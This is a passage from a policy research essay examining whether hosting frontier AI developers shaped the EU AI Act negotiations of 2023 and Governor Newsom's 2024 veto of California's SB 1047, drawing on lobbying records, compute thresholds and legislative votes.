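The four models known to be above the threshold in December 2023 were GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Inflection-2 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google had announced days before the agreement. Mistral Large followed in February 2024, shortly before the European Parliament formally approved the Act in March. The EU therefore hosted no developer with a known model above the threshold when negotiators settled the main terms.

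The EU's position was also weak at lower levels of training compute. Rahman and colleagues counted 81 models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the EU's threshold, as of the end of March 2024. American organisations had developed 43, Chinese organisations 19 and British organisations 6, while 3 were collaborations between countries. All other countries, including the whole EU, accounted for the remaining 10.

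By the time of the veto, California's share was between two thirds and three quarters, compared with 79% in the full list. All seven Californian developers in the first table already had a model above 10^25 FLOP.

SB 1047's threshold, however, was 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above that threshold. California therefore hosted no publicly known model large enough for the bill to cover when Newsom vetoed it, which means that each jurisdiction had a count of zero under its own threshold when it decided.

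California and the EU differed in which companies were likely to cross the threshold soon. California had seven developers within a factor of ten of SB 1047's threshold, and growth was fast enough that Epoch AI later projected about 30 notable models above it by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. Legislators write rules for models that don't exist yet, so it makes sense to count established companies that seem likely to be covered. On that basis, Mistral counts as a home developer for the EU in December 2023, whether or not negotiators set the threshold to spare it.

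## What the AI Act negotiations show

When EU negotiators settled the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models in December 2023, the EU developers closest to the frontier were Mistral, then less than eight months old, and Aleph Alpha, a German start-up that also trained large language models. Both argued that the EU should regulate uses of AI rather than the models themselves. France and Germany took up this argument, Italy joined them, and for about a month it looked as if a voluntary code would replace the strictest model rules.

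### From no model rules to a deadlock

The Commission proposes EU laws. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each adopt a position on the proposal, and the three institutions usually settle the final text in closed negotiations called trilogues. Governments take turns holding the Council presidency for six months each, and the presidency drafts the Council's compromises.

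The Commission's April 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by intended use and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. France, which held the Council presidency in the first half of 2022, wanted to add some. According to TIME's *E.U.'s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members*, it proposed rules in May 2022 that would cover these models however people used them and set requirements for their training data.

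*The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* (Wang 2025), an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, compares the successive drafts of the Act and the lobbying around each. Google told the Commission that some of the duties proposed by the French presidency were difficult or even impossible to meet in practice. In November 2022, 23 companies and research bodies, including Microsoft, asked the Czech presidency to delete the separate chapter on general-purpose AI, and the US government had circulated a paper with similar objections. The Council kept the chapter in its December position but left the duties themselves to later implementing acts. Mistral didn't exist yet, and Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, said as late as 2023 that the company had done no lobbying. So American companies and European trade associations won this concession without help from either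 start-up.

OpenAI released ChatGPT just as the Council was finishing its position, and Parliament then took a stricter one. On 14 June 2023 it voted for binding duties on every "foundation model", the usual term that year for a general-purpose model. At the end of the month, more than 150 executives of European companies signed an open letter against the vote. They warned that compliance costs would be disproportionate, innovative companies would move abroad and investors would withdraw. One of the organisers, Cédric O, was a co-founder of Mistral and a former French minister. Another organiser chaired the board of Airbus, and the signatories included the head of Siemens Energy, so the letter represented many companies that would use these models rather than train them.

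In October the Spanish presidency proposed a compromise with a stricter tier of rules for the most capable models, including checks by outside auditors. French, German and Italian officials rejected any binding rules for foundation models at a Council working group on 9 November. Parliament's negotiators walked away from the talks, according to *Byte by byte*, a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks corporate lobbying. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023) reported that the whole law was at risk by 10 November.

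On 18 November, the three governments set out their position in a non-paper, an informal diplomatic document. In Italy, France and Germany's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), they asked for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would have to publish a model card describing a model's capabilities and limits. There would be no sanctions at first. A sanctions system could follow only if developers repeatedly broke the codes without correcting the problem, and after an impact assessment. A Parliament official told Euractiv that this was "a declaration of war".

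The Commission tried to rescue the talks a day later with a weaker plan, which would have put the most powerful models under an additional, non-binding code. Nobody formally agreed to it, but two officials told TIME that they expected further negotiations to centre on it. As late as 27 November, the Spanish presidency said that it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act', European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. Twelve days later, after a final session of about 36 hours, the negotiators agreed on binding duties for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

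### The three texts, duty by duty

| | Parliament, June 2023 | Three governments, November 2023 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Every foundation model | Every foundation model, with no stricter tier | Every general-purpose model, with a stricter tier above 10^25 FLOP |
| Legal force | Binding | Codes of conduct, no sanctions at first | Binding, with fines from August 2026 |
| Documentation | Extensive technical documents, and instructions for companies building on the model | A model card | Technical documents, and information for companies building on the model; exemption for open-source models below the stricter tier |
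| Risk assessment and mitigation | Every model | No binding duty | Stricter tier only |
| Testing | Every model, involving independent experts | Test results could appear on the model card | Stricter tier only, no outside experts required |
| Quality of training data | Only datasets that meet data-governance rules | No duty | No equivalent duty |
| Copyright | Summary of copyrighted training data, for generative models | No duty | Copyright policy and summary of training content, for every model |

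Parliament lost most of what it had wanted for models below the threshold. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) concludes that only "a set of transparency rules" survived for these models. Wang likewise treats the December deal as the last step in a long retreat.

That fairly describes the change since June, but not the change over the last three weeks. Wang reports that the compromise of 20 November set the threshold for the stricter tier at 10^26 FLOP. The final law lowered it to 10^25 and made the duties in that tier binding. By late November, Parliament's negotiators were asking for technical information for companies that build on a model, and for binding rules on cybersecurity, evaluation and testing for models with systemic risk. The final law included all of these. The three governments secured a first year without sanctions after the duties took effect, but the law fixed the date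 on which fines would begin, whereas their paper had made sanctions depend on a later decision.

A stricter tier for the most capable models would have applied mainly to American companies, so the three governments' opposition to it is puzzling if they wanted to shield home companies. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that an earlier proposal would have made the code binding only on major providers, mostly American, and that the three governments objected because customers might then trust smaller European providers less. Perhaps they also expected Mistral to grow into the upper tier. Either way, they rejected the discriminatory arrangement that the home-jurisdiction hypothesis would predict.

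The final law nevertheless fits prediction 3, that duties on foreign firms outlast duties on home firms. The duties that negotiators dropped for smaller models would have burdened Mistral and Aleph Alpha, while the strictest duties they kept applied to models that only Californian companies were known to have in December 2023. A rule aimed at the most dangerous models would have had the same effect, so this outcome can't show that nationality was the reason.

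### How the start-ups reached their governments

O was France's junior minister for digital affairs until May 2022. At a conference in New York that year, he said "we need more regulation" and accepted that Europe might end up with different rules from the United States. He co-founded Mistral in April 2023 and advised it on public affairs until February 2024. Mistral opened a Brussels lobbying office in the summer of 2023, with O in charge of EU relations, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023). By October 2023 he was warning that the AI Act could "kill" Mistral.

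O disputes that this was a reversal. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026), O told a French parliamentary inquiry under oath in May 2026 that these positions had not changed "one iota" and that the disputed rules entered the text only in September 2023. The date is hard to accept, since O helped organise the open letter against Parliament's model rules in June 2023. The rest of the denial is more plausible. The New York remark was about regulation in general, and O still supports strict rules for risky uses of AI, including AI products for children, which O's new company sells.

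Mistral had unusual access to the French government for a company with about 20 employees. O and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, both sat on the government's advisory committee on generative AI. President Emmanuel Macron invited Mistral and another start-up, Dust, to dinner at the Élysée Palace. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that the highest level of the state had made an announcement based on something he had said the week before. That announcement may well have been about funding, although campaigners often cite his post as proof of influence on the AI Act. Polu posted it in mid-June 2023, five months before the three-government paper and in the same month that Macron announced €500 million for AI "champions".

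Ministers' statements late in the negotiations are better evidence. At the British AI safety summit in November, the French finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, named Mistral as a promising company while arguing that Europe must innovate "before regulating" and that the Act should cover uses and not models, which was also Mistral's position.

Corporate Europe Observatory reports that in Germany, Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, including with Chancellor Olaf Scholz. In August its chief executive, Jonas Andrulis, met the cabinet at its retreat in Meseberg. Papers obtained by the campaign group LobbyControl show that the company insisted the law should regulate applications rather than models. Robert Habeck, the economy minister, then cited Aleph Alpha as a company that might struggle with rules that very large firms could manage.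 When Aleph Alpha announced a $500 million funding round, Habeck appeared at its press conference and said that with the best regulation but "no European companies, we haven't won much".

The German government also had an interest in Aleph Alpha as a customer. The state of Baden-Württemberg already used the company's technology in its administration, and the digital minister, Volker Wissing, wanted the federal government to follow. Aleph Alpha described its own role more modestly. A spokesperson told TIME that it had advised lawmakers on what the technology could do and had recommended a "technology-based approach".

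Both chief executives were content with the result. Mensch called the final law "perfectly manageable for us", and Andrulis said the current version was fine and credited work "on the finish line". Both had opposed regulating the models at all, so these comments show that they found the terms acceptable, not that they got what they had asked for.

### How good the evidence is

Most of the detailed record comes from three campaign groups: Corporate Europe Observatory, LobbyControl and the French Observatoire des Multinationales. They oppose corporate influence on lawmaking and look for it. Their counts of meetings are fairly reliable because they rest largely on official registers and documents released under freedom of information laws. Their judgements about what the meetings achieved are less reliable. In November 2023 Corporate Europe Observatory mainly blamed large American companies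 for weakening the rules for AI models, but four months later it concluded that Mistral and Aleph Alpha had "tipped the scales".

Wang's thesis comes closest to testing that second conclusion. Wang considers three reasons why the start-ups might have succeeded where larger companies had failed: better access to their home governments, different lobbying methods or arguments, and more credible technical information. Wang rejects the second because both groups combined private meetings with public warnings and argued that strict rules would harm European competitiveness. On the third, Wang finds that the start-ups offered no more technical detail than Google or OpenAI, but that politicians trusted the start-ups more because they were European. The remaining explanations, access and identity, both depend on where a company is based. However, Wang relies on the same campaign groups for much of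 the evidence about access, so the thesis doesn't independently confirm their account.

*Negotiating the EU AI Act* (Haziyev, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, gives more weight to national traditions. France's centralised state tends to build national champions and is wary of depending on foreign technology, while Germany's federal system and coordinated economy favour caution and legal clarity. These traditions help explain why France led and Germany followed. But they're much older than the dispute, so they can't easily explain why France drafted strict model rules in 2022 and opposed them in 2023.

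A broader study used news articles to identify 27 patterns of corporate influence on AI policy, according to the University of Edinburgh's summary, *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News coverage can show which methods companies use, but it provides little evidence of whether domestic companies lobby more effectively than foreign ones.

The companies' later testimony complicates the view that they were privileged insiders. Mensch told the same French inquiry in May 2026 that American companies had far more lobbyists in Brussels and that "they are the ones who win" (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026). He also said that Mistral employed five people on compliance, covering privacy and copyright law as well as the AI Act. He thought this was bearable for a company of 1,000 but would frighten off someone starting a new one. Mensch has an obvious interest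 in this argument, but his account of lobbying fits the numbers from Brussels, where Mistral had a very small presence.

### American lobbying and European lobbying

Prediction 4 was that lawmakers respond more to lobbying by home firms than by foreign firms. Foreign firms lobbied much more. By mid-October 2023, members of the European Parliament had registered 277 meetings on AI that year, 185 of them with companies and trade associations. Google, Microsoft and the American Chamber of Commerce had the most. OpenAI had seven, and Wang counts three for Mistral. Google also had ten meetings on AI with commissioners or their staff, almost as many as all civil society groups together. Meta sent governments a 134-page document with its preferred wording for dozens of articles.

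In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the Act. Thierry Breton, the responsible commissioner, replied that the rules were not up for bargaining, and Altman withdrew the threat within two days. Parliament was largely unmoved and passed its strict text three weeks later. O also raised the prospect of a loss when he warned that the Act could kill Mistral, but by then two of the largest EU governments were making a similar argument.

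But the comparison is imperfect. American companies had helped soften the Council's text in 2022, before the start-ups got involved. Corporate Europe Observatory also credits them in part for Parliament's decision in spring 2023 to stop treating all general-purpose AI as high-risk. And that June, the argument moved from Parliament, which favoured strict rules, to a negotiation in which governments had half the say, so lobbying against the rules would probably have become more effective even without Mistral.

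Of Microsoft, Google and Mistral, Microsoft seems to have ended up closest to its stated position, which does not fit well with the claim that the start-ups won and the Americans lost. In October 2023 Microsoft recommended stricter duties only for the most capable models, identified by the amount of computation used to train them. It accepted technical documentation, wanted to remove references to independent experts, and opposed the summary of copyrighted training data. The final text matches all of these positions except the one on the summary. Google wanted negotiators to reject the upper tier, but they kept it. Mistral's Arthur Mensch had told TIME that regulating foundation models "did not make sense", but the final text regulates them.

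The start-ups may still have made that outcome possible. Once three governments were demanding no binding rules, a law with strict rules only for the largest models became the middle position. If so, foreign companies benefited from pressure that only home companies could have generated. This gives Prediction 4 some support, mostly because two small companies received so much attention for so few meetings in Brussels, but it doesn't show that foreign companies needed the start-ups.

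### Whether Mistral served Microsoft's interests

In February 2024, before Parliament had formally approved the Act, Mistral and Microsoft announced a partnership that included a €15 million investment. Mistral had spent the previous year warning against dependence on American technology. Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Microsoft had used Mistral as a front for its lobbying.

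Two facts make the suspicion reasonable. Corporate Europe Observatory cites the journalist Luca Bertuzzi's observation that Microsoft, Google and other large companies lobbied less towards the end of the AI Act talks, with Mistral doing their "dirty work". Bertuzzi later reported, in *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* (2024), that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the investment talks with Mistral had taken "some months of work". The two companies were therefore negotiating while Mistral was lobbying.

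The claim that Mistral acted for Microsoft needs more evidence than this. Mistral had its own reasons to oppose the rules, and Cédric O was campaigning against them by June 2023. Microsoft's investment was small compared with the €105 million that Mistral had raised within weeks of its founding. The companies also wanted different things in the autumn, when Microsoft accepted binding duties for the most capable models and Mistral argued against regulating models at all. A large company can stop making a useful argument when it sees a smaller company making it more credibly. Olson described how members of a group benefit from a campaign that someone else pays for, which explains why American lobbying faded even if the two companies had no agreement.

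Whether Microsoft was behind Mistral's campaign has limited bearing on the home-jurisdiction hypothesis. Even if it had been, Microsoft would have needed a French company to reach the French government. Being based in France would still be an advantage, though a foreign company could partly buy it.

### Which governments resisted

Prediction 5 was that member states with developers would resist most. France and Germany both fit, but France is the stronger case because its position changed after Mistral appeared. It had proposed rules for AI models as president of the Council in 2022, and Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* described the joint paper of November 2023 as a "U-turn".

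ChatGPT was released between France's 2022 draft of rules for AI models and its later opposition to such rules, and it showed every government how much money might be at stake. The 2022 text also may not fully reflect French preferences, since a presidency is supposed to find a compromise among all member states. A French spokesperson told TIME that France had defended "proportionate and balanced" regulation from the beginning. Still, France's switch from drafting model rules to leading the opposition to them is hard to explain without some new French interest, and Mistral is the obvious candidate.

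Italy is the main exception. It had no developer comparable to Mistral or Aleph Alpha, and its mission in Brussels didn't respond to TIME's questions. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) says the three governments acted "essentially to protect" the two start-ups, but that alone would be a strange motive for Italy. Industrial cooperation is a likelier explanation. In late October, the three countries' economy ministers met in Rome and promised to reduce "unnecessary administrative burdens" on companies, a phrase repeated in the joint paper three weeks later. Italy may have joined because it wanted a share of a future European industry, or because it valued an alliance with France and Germany.

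The paper refers to allowing "European players" to emerge, which covers possible future companies as much as those that already existed. Wissing gave a similar reason when Reuters' *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023) broke the story, saying that Europe had to regulate applications and not the technology if it wanted "to play in the top AI league worldwide". A government can hold that view even if no AI developer is based in its country.

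Spain had no frontier developer, but its proposals are weak evidence of the rules it would have wanted as an ordinary member, because it held the Council presidency until December. A deal would count as a success for its presidency, and Belgium, which was next, would have had only a few weeks to finish the law before the European elections interrupted the work. Spain therefore had a reason to propose whatever Parliament and the other governments might both accept. In October that was a stricter tier with outside checks, and by late November it was a code of conduct.

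Two of the three governments that objected hosted a developer and the third, Italy, did not. The most visible government on the other side was acting as a broker. The three objectors were also the EU's three largest economies, and large countries may be more willing to hold up a law or more confident that they can build an AI industry. Prediction 5 holds for the two governments where it was most likely to hold, but Italy's objection shows that a government could resist without hosting a developer.

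Inside Parliament, nationality seems to have counted for less. Brando Benifei, an Italian and one of the two members in charge of the file, had wanted the rules for models in the text of the law. Axel Voss, a German conservative, said Parliament could not accept the three governments' proposal, although in March he had criticised a plan to label ChatGPT-like systems high-risk. The home companies' influence worked through the national ministries that ran industrial policy. Members of Parliament have no such role and answer to voters and party groups.

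### Whether the threshold spared Mistral

On the day of the deal, the only models known to exceed the 10^25 FLOP threshold came from developers in California. The threshold would therefore have suited a negotiator who wanted to bind American companies and spare European ones.

The separation lasted eleven weeks, until Mistral released Mistral Large in February 2024. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the model was trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the threshold. By the time the duties applied in August 2025, Mistral had also released Mistral Large 2, at an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Anyone who knew how quickly training runs were growing would have expected Mistral to reach the threshold before the duties applied.

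Negotiators lowered the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP during the talks, which also suggests that protecting Mistral was not their main aim. At 10^26, Mistral Large would have had about a ninth of the computation needed to qualify, and no known model from any company would have qualified until early 2025. The lower threshold immediately covered the leading American models and put Mistral next in line.

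Mensch called the law manageable around the time Mistral Large came out, and presumably knew roughly how much computation had gone into the model. This suggests that Mistral had come to find the duties themselves tolerable, and not only that it expected to escape them.

### Two ways to read the outcome

One reading is that the negotiations show the home-jurisdiction mechanism working on a very small scale. Two start-ups, one with about 20 employees, had more influence on their governments than some of the world's richest companies had had on Parliament. They helped to turn France from a sponsor of rules for models into the leading opponent of those rules, and the EU came within weeks of a law that placed no binding duties on the most powerful models beyond basic transparency. If so small an industry could do this, one the size of California's might have secured that law.

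The other reading of the negotiations emphasizes that the EU's three largest member states, two of them with a company to protect, asked for a code without sanctions and got a law with binding duties and fines. They needed only one more government to block the law in the Council, which takes at least four governments representing more than 35% of the EU's population. The three represented about 47%. But they also wanted an AI Act of some kind, so they stood to lose if the talks collapsed. Parliament could hold out because it knew this, and because it had elections coming and had promised voters a law.

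The evidence supports the weak form of the hypothesis better than the strong one. Home companies very probably helped to soften the rules, but ChatGPT, American lobbying and a general worry about competitiveness also influenced the negotiations, and their separate effects can't be measured from a single case. It is much less certain that a larger home industry would have stopped the rules altogether. It would have had more employees, more investment and more governments on its side. But Mistral and Aleph Alpha were persuasive partly because they were small, so ministers could present them as Europe's chance to escape dependence on American companies and as firms that heavy rules might destroy. A European OpenAI or Google could have made neither argument, and Parliament might have been as hostile to such a company as it was to Altman.

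## What the fight over SB 1047 shows

OpenAI and Google are based in California, yet both houses of the state legislature passed SB 1047. Governor Newsom then vetoed it. The home-jurisdiction hypothesis therefore has to explain why the governor rejected the bill when the legislature passed it.

### From introduction to veto

Scott Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, which reproduces the legislature's action history, lists nine votes on the bill between April and August.

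| Date in 2024 | Body | Ayes–noes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9–0 |
| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11–0 |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5–0 |
| 21 May | Senate | 32–1 |
| 18 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 8–0 |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9–1 |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11–3 |
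| 28 August | Assembly | 48–16 |
| 29 August | Senate, on the Assembly's changes | 30–9 |

Legislators amended the bill ten times. Senate opposition grew from one vote in May to nine in August, even though the last rounds of amendments made the bill lighter. Industry lobbied much harder over the summer, which may explain the increase. A more ordinary explanation is party. In the Assembly vote on 28 August, nine of the 16 members who voted no were Republicans, and only two Republicans voted for the bill (California State Assembly, *Assembly Journal*, 2024).

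*Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, gave the Assembly vote as 49–15, but the Assembly journal, which is the official record, lists 48 ayes. That was 61% of the sitting members, a comfortable majority but six votes short of the 54 needed to override a veto. Another 15 members didn't vote, which is a common way to oppose a bill quietly in Sacramento.

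### What the amendments changed

The amendments didn't all favour industry. In the version that reached the Assembly, a developer could exempt a model from most duties by certifying, before training it, that it would have no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the June analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes this objection at length. The committee responded by abolishing the exemption, so every developer of a covered model faced the full duties. It also made outside audits compulsory. The committee's staff, who were officials of the state that hosts the industry, described the bill's requirements as "not onerous" and basic risk assessments as "the bare minimum that Californians should expect".

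The August amendments went mostly the other way. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote for one of the advocacy groups sponsoring the bill, says the changes addressed the concerns of people who wanted to protect California's "thriving and competitive AI ecosystem". The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 1047* show what legislators removed.

| | June 2024 | Final bill |
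|---|---|---|
| State oversight | A new Frontier Model Division to review developers' certifications and accredit auditors | No division; the attorney general receives compliance statements |
| Yearly statement by the developer | Certification under penalty of perjury | Statement of compliance, with no new perjury offence |
| Safety standard | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | Reasonable care |
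| Outside audits | From 2028 | From 2026 |
| Further training of a covered model | Covered from 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Covered from that amount only if it also cost over $10 million |
| Basis for penalties | Cost of developing the model, excluding labour | Cost of the training computation |

Anthropic had made its support conditional on several changes, including the removal of the Frontier Model Division. Wiener told an audience of start-up founders that he was open to removing it, and he later did. A home developer therefore won a real concession, in public, within weeks, but it is less clear that it won because it was based in California. Prediction 4 is that lobbying by home firms moves lawmakers more than lobbying by foreign firms. California barely tests this, because nearly all the developers that lobbied were Californian.

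### Who stood where

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. LAist's *Why Silicon Valley wants to kill this AI bill* (2024) quotes Meta's complaint that the bill would deter innovation in California "at a time where we should be promoting it". Meta, which gives away the weights of its Llama models, was particularly worried about open models. It argued that developers would stop releasing weights if they might be responsible for what others did with them. The June amendments had already limited the shutdown duty to copies that a developer controls, which addressed part of this objection but not the concern about liability.

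OpenAI's opposition drew the most comment because its chief executive had asked Congress for a licensing agency in 2023. The company answered that rules for frontier models should be federal. A company can consistently want regulation and dislike a particular bill, but preferring federal rules places very little burden on it while Congress isn't passing any.

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, and Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, were as active as the developers. Ghaffary (2024) reported that both, like OpenAI, had registered lobbyists working on the bill. Neither trains frontier models, and few of the start-ups they fund would have come near the $100 million floor. They argued that the bill would hurt start-ups indirectly, because start-ups build on free models and would face higher costs if companies were discouraged from releasing them. Ion Stoica, a co-founder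 of the data company Databricks, predicted that under the bill, foreign open models, probably Chinese ones, would overtake American ones within a year. Chinese developers took the lead in open models without the bill, so SB 1047 probably would not have been the deciding factor.

Much of the organised opposition came through trade associations. The committee's June analysis lists 19 registered opponents, none of them a frontier developer under its own name. They include technology groups such as TechNet, as well as associations of fuel retailers and land title companies. Another technology group, the Chamber of Progress, argued in line with Stigler's theory of regulation that the bill would "entrench the largest incumbent players", although it was itself speaking for incumbents, and its corporate partners include Google.

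The same analysis lists 39 supporters, mostly AI safety organisations and small companies, plus the state council of a large service workers' union. Olson would have expected people who each gain a little safety to stay unorganised, but three nonprofits organised on their behalf, well enough to get the bill through both houses. The number of supporters doesn't measure their influence, since the Chamber of Commerce has more than an AI safety student group at Harvard.

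Of the seven Californian developers that had already trained a model above 10^25 FLOP, three opposed the bill and two leaned towards it. After the August amendments, Anthropic wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it still found parts of it "concerning or ambiguous to us" (quoted in West Hawaii Today, *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill*, 2024). Elon Musk, who owned xAI, wrote on 26 August that it was a "tough call" but that California should probably pass the bill. Musk had warned about AI risk for a decade and was also suing OpenAI, so his motives are unclear.

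Some employees also disagreed with their employers about SB 1047. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that year, told CalMatters that the bill would have either prevented a safety violation he said he witnessed in 2022 or led someone to report it. In September, more than 100 current and former employees of the leading developers urged Newsom to sign the bill. This weakens Stigler's argument about votes, which assumes that people who work in an industry want what its owners want.

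On 15 August, eight California Democrats in the US House of Representatives asked Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. They argued that it focused on extreme risks and neglected present harms, that federal testing standards weren't ready, and that companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold models from Californians. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, publicly opposed the bill the next day. ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures* lists her among the critics who argued that it would "kill California tech", a phrase Y Combinator and more than 130 founders had used earlier that summer.

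### The threats to leave

Opponents mostly predicted that other people would leave. Google wrote that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment". The Chamber of Commerce wrote that it made AI business "too risky in California". OpenAI warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would go elsewhere. None of the three large opponents publicly committed to moving. OpenAI appears to have come closest. In August, Bloomberg reported that the company had paused talks about expanding its San Francisco offices because of uncertainty over regulation in the state.

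Wiener's legal answer was that the duties came with doing business in California, so moving away wouldn't avoid them. He also told the founders at Y Combinator that when California passed a privacy law in 2018, people in technology said that "everyone was going to leave California", but they stayed.

The legal answer doesn't address the OpenAI report, because California would lose the new offices even if the bill still applied to the company. Companies also move their headquarters for reasons that have little to do with avoiding a law. In July 2024, Musk announced that SpaceX and the social network X would move to Texas, citing a Californian law about schools and transgender pupils as the provocation. So a governor couldn't dismiss the possibility that companies would move. But the legislature heard the same warnings and passed the bill by three to one among members who voted, so the warnings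 didn't stop every politician with something to lose.

### Reading the veto message

Newsom gave three main objections. First, the bill selected models by size and cost, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller specialised models might turn out "equally or even more dangerous". Second, it ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting, and so would apply "stringent standards to even the most basic functions". Third, it wasn't "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities.

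Wiener replied, in a statement published by the California State Senate, that the governor had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. That's a fair description, but the two complaints are compatible. If computation is a bad proxy for danger, a threshold based on it will cover harmless uses and miss dangerous small models. But the governor didn't explain in his message how a rule about uses would deal with the harms SB 1047 was about. Someone could use a model to help make a biological weapon even if its developer had released it for writing emails.

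Newsom's later conduct is a better check on how much these objections mattered to him. SB 53, which he signed a year later, also selects models by computation and ignores the setting in which people use them, so his first two objections apply to it almost word for word. Perhaps a crude threshold is tolerable when the duty is to publish documents, but not when a failure of care leads to a lawsuit. If so, his main objection in 2024 was to the weight of the duties rather than the threshold. His third objection is more consistent with his signing SB 53, because by then a group of experts he had appointed had produced a report on frontier models, and the bill drew on its recommendations.

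The industry also preferred regulating uses. The Chamber of Commerce had complained in June that SB 1047 "regulates AI technology as opposed to its high-risk applications", and Mistral and Aleph Alpha had said much the same to their governments the year before. Newsom may have taken the argument from lobbyists, or may have found it convincing, as many academics did. But he didn't accept the industry's whole case. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) asked legislators to support a national approach instead, and Newsom rejected this, writing that a "California-only approach may well be warranted".

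The veto message's sentence about 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies is separate from its objections to the bill. It opens a paragraph that ends with Newsom taking seriously "the responsibility to regulate this industry", so on its face it is a reason to act. The message doesn't mention companies leaving, jobs or tax revenue. The governor's office also repeated the figure when it announced that he had signed SB 53, so the figure can't do much to explain either the veto or the signature. Supporters of SB 1047 cited location too. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited AI researchers, called California "a natural place for that to start", because the technology had taken off there.

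Newsom's remarks before the veto are more informative, because he did not yet have a decision to defend and so was less likely to be rationalising. At an AI symposium in May, he warned that over-regulating or chasing "a shiny object" could "put ourselves in a perilous position", and added that the state had an obligation to lead. On 17 September, at a conference run by the software company Salesforce, he said he was worried about the chilling effect SB 1047 could have, especially on open-source developers. However, both audiences were from the industry and presumably welcomed the remarks.

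Together, these statements make it very likely that California's position in AI counted against the bill in the governor's decision, but they don't establish that it was decisive. He might have written about the thresholds to avoid saying that he wanted to protect local companies, or he might have sincerely disliked the thresholds and boasted about the companies anyway. The strong form of the hypothesis requires that he would have signed the same bill in a state with few developers, and none of his statements directly address that.

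Newsom's other decisions that month suggest that he was willing to place some burden on home developers. Fortune reported that he had recently signed 17 other AI bills. One of them, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. Another, SB 942, requires large providers to offer a tool for detecting content their systems have made. Both laws apply to OpenAI and Google, but complying with them costs far less than complying with SB 1047 would have, as the weak form of the explanation predicts.

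### A host legislature that voted yes

The main evidence against the hypothesis in California is that both houses of the legislature passed SB 1047. If hosting developers makes politicians reluctant to regulate them, it should have affected the 120 legislators as well as the governor, who vetoed the bill.

If hosting AI developers makes legislators more cautious about regulating them, the effect should have been strongest near the companies. Wiener, who wrote the bill, represents San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. The city's two Assembly members, Matt Haney and Phil Ting, voted for it. So did Marc Berman, whose district includes Google's home city of Mountain View. Evan Low, whose district includes Nvidia's home city of Santa Clara, voted against it, but the other six Democrats who voted no came from places like Sacramento, Bakersfield and Orange County. There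 is no sign in the Assembly vote that having a developer in the district made a member more cautious.

Several members of Congress from the same places opposed the bill. Three of the eight House Democrats who asked for a veto, Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, represented Silicon Valley, and Pelosi, who also opposed the bill, represented San Francisco. Their voters and local companies were roughly the same as those of the state legislators, so something else must explain the difference. One possible explanation is that members of Congress lose influence when states write the rules first. Another is that they depend more on technology industry donations, which matter more in national politics.

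The hypothesis still has a reasonable defence. Lindblom's mechanism works on officials whom voters blame for the economy, which mostly means the governor. A member of the Assembly has one vote in 80 and can support a popular bill knowing that someone else will answer for the consequences. Some may even have counted on a veto. The bill seemed popular. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* mentions an April poll in which most Californians supported it, although the pollster was a think tank that favours regulation and few respondents are likely to have known the details.

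This reply saves the hypothesis by narrowing it to the claim that hosting developers restrains a government's chief executive, or whoever else voters hold responsible for growth. One case supports that narrower claim. The reply also makes the outcome depend heavily on who held the office, since another governor with the same 32 companies in the state might have signed the bill.

### What research on AI lobbying adds

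In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues studied how the industry influences American policy on general-purpose AI. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, around the time Wiener introduced the bill. Two were with current or former congressional staffers, five with researchers, six with people in American civil society and four with people at European or British organisations. They showed each interviewee a list of ways industry might influence policy and asked which mattered most.

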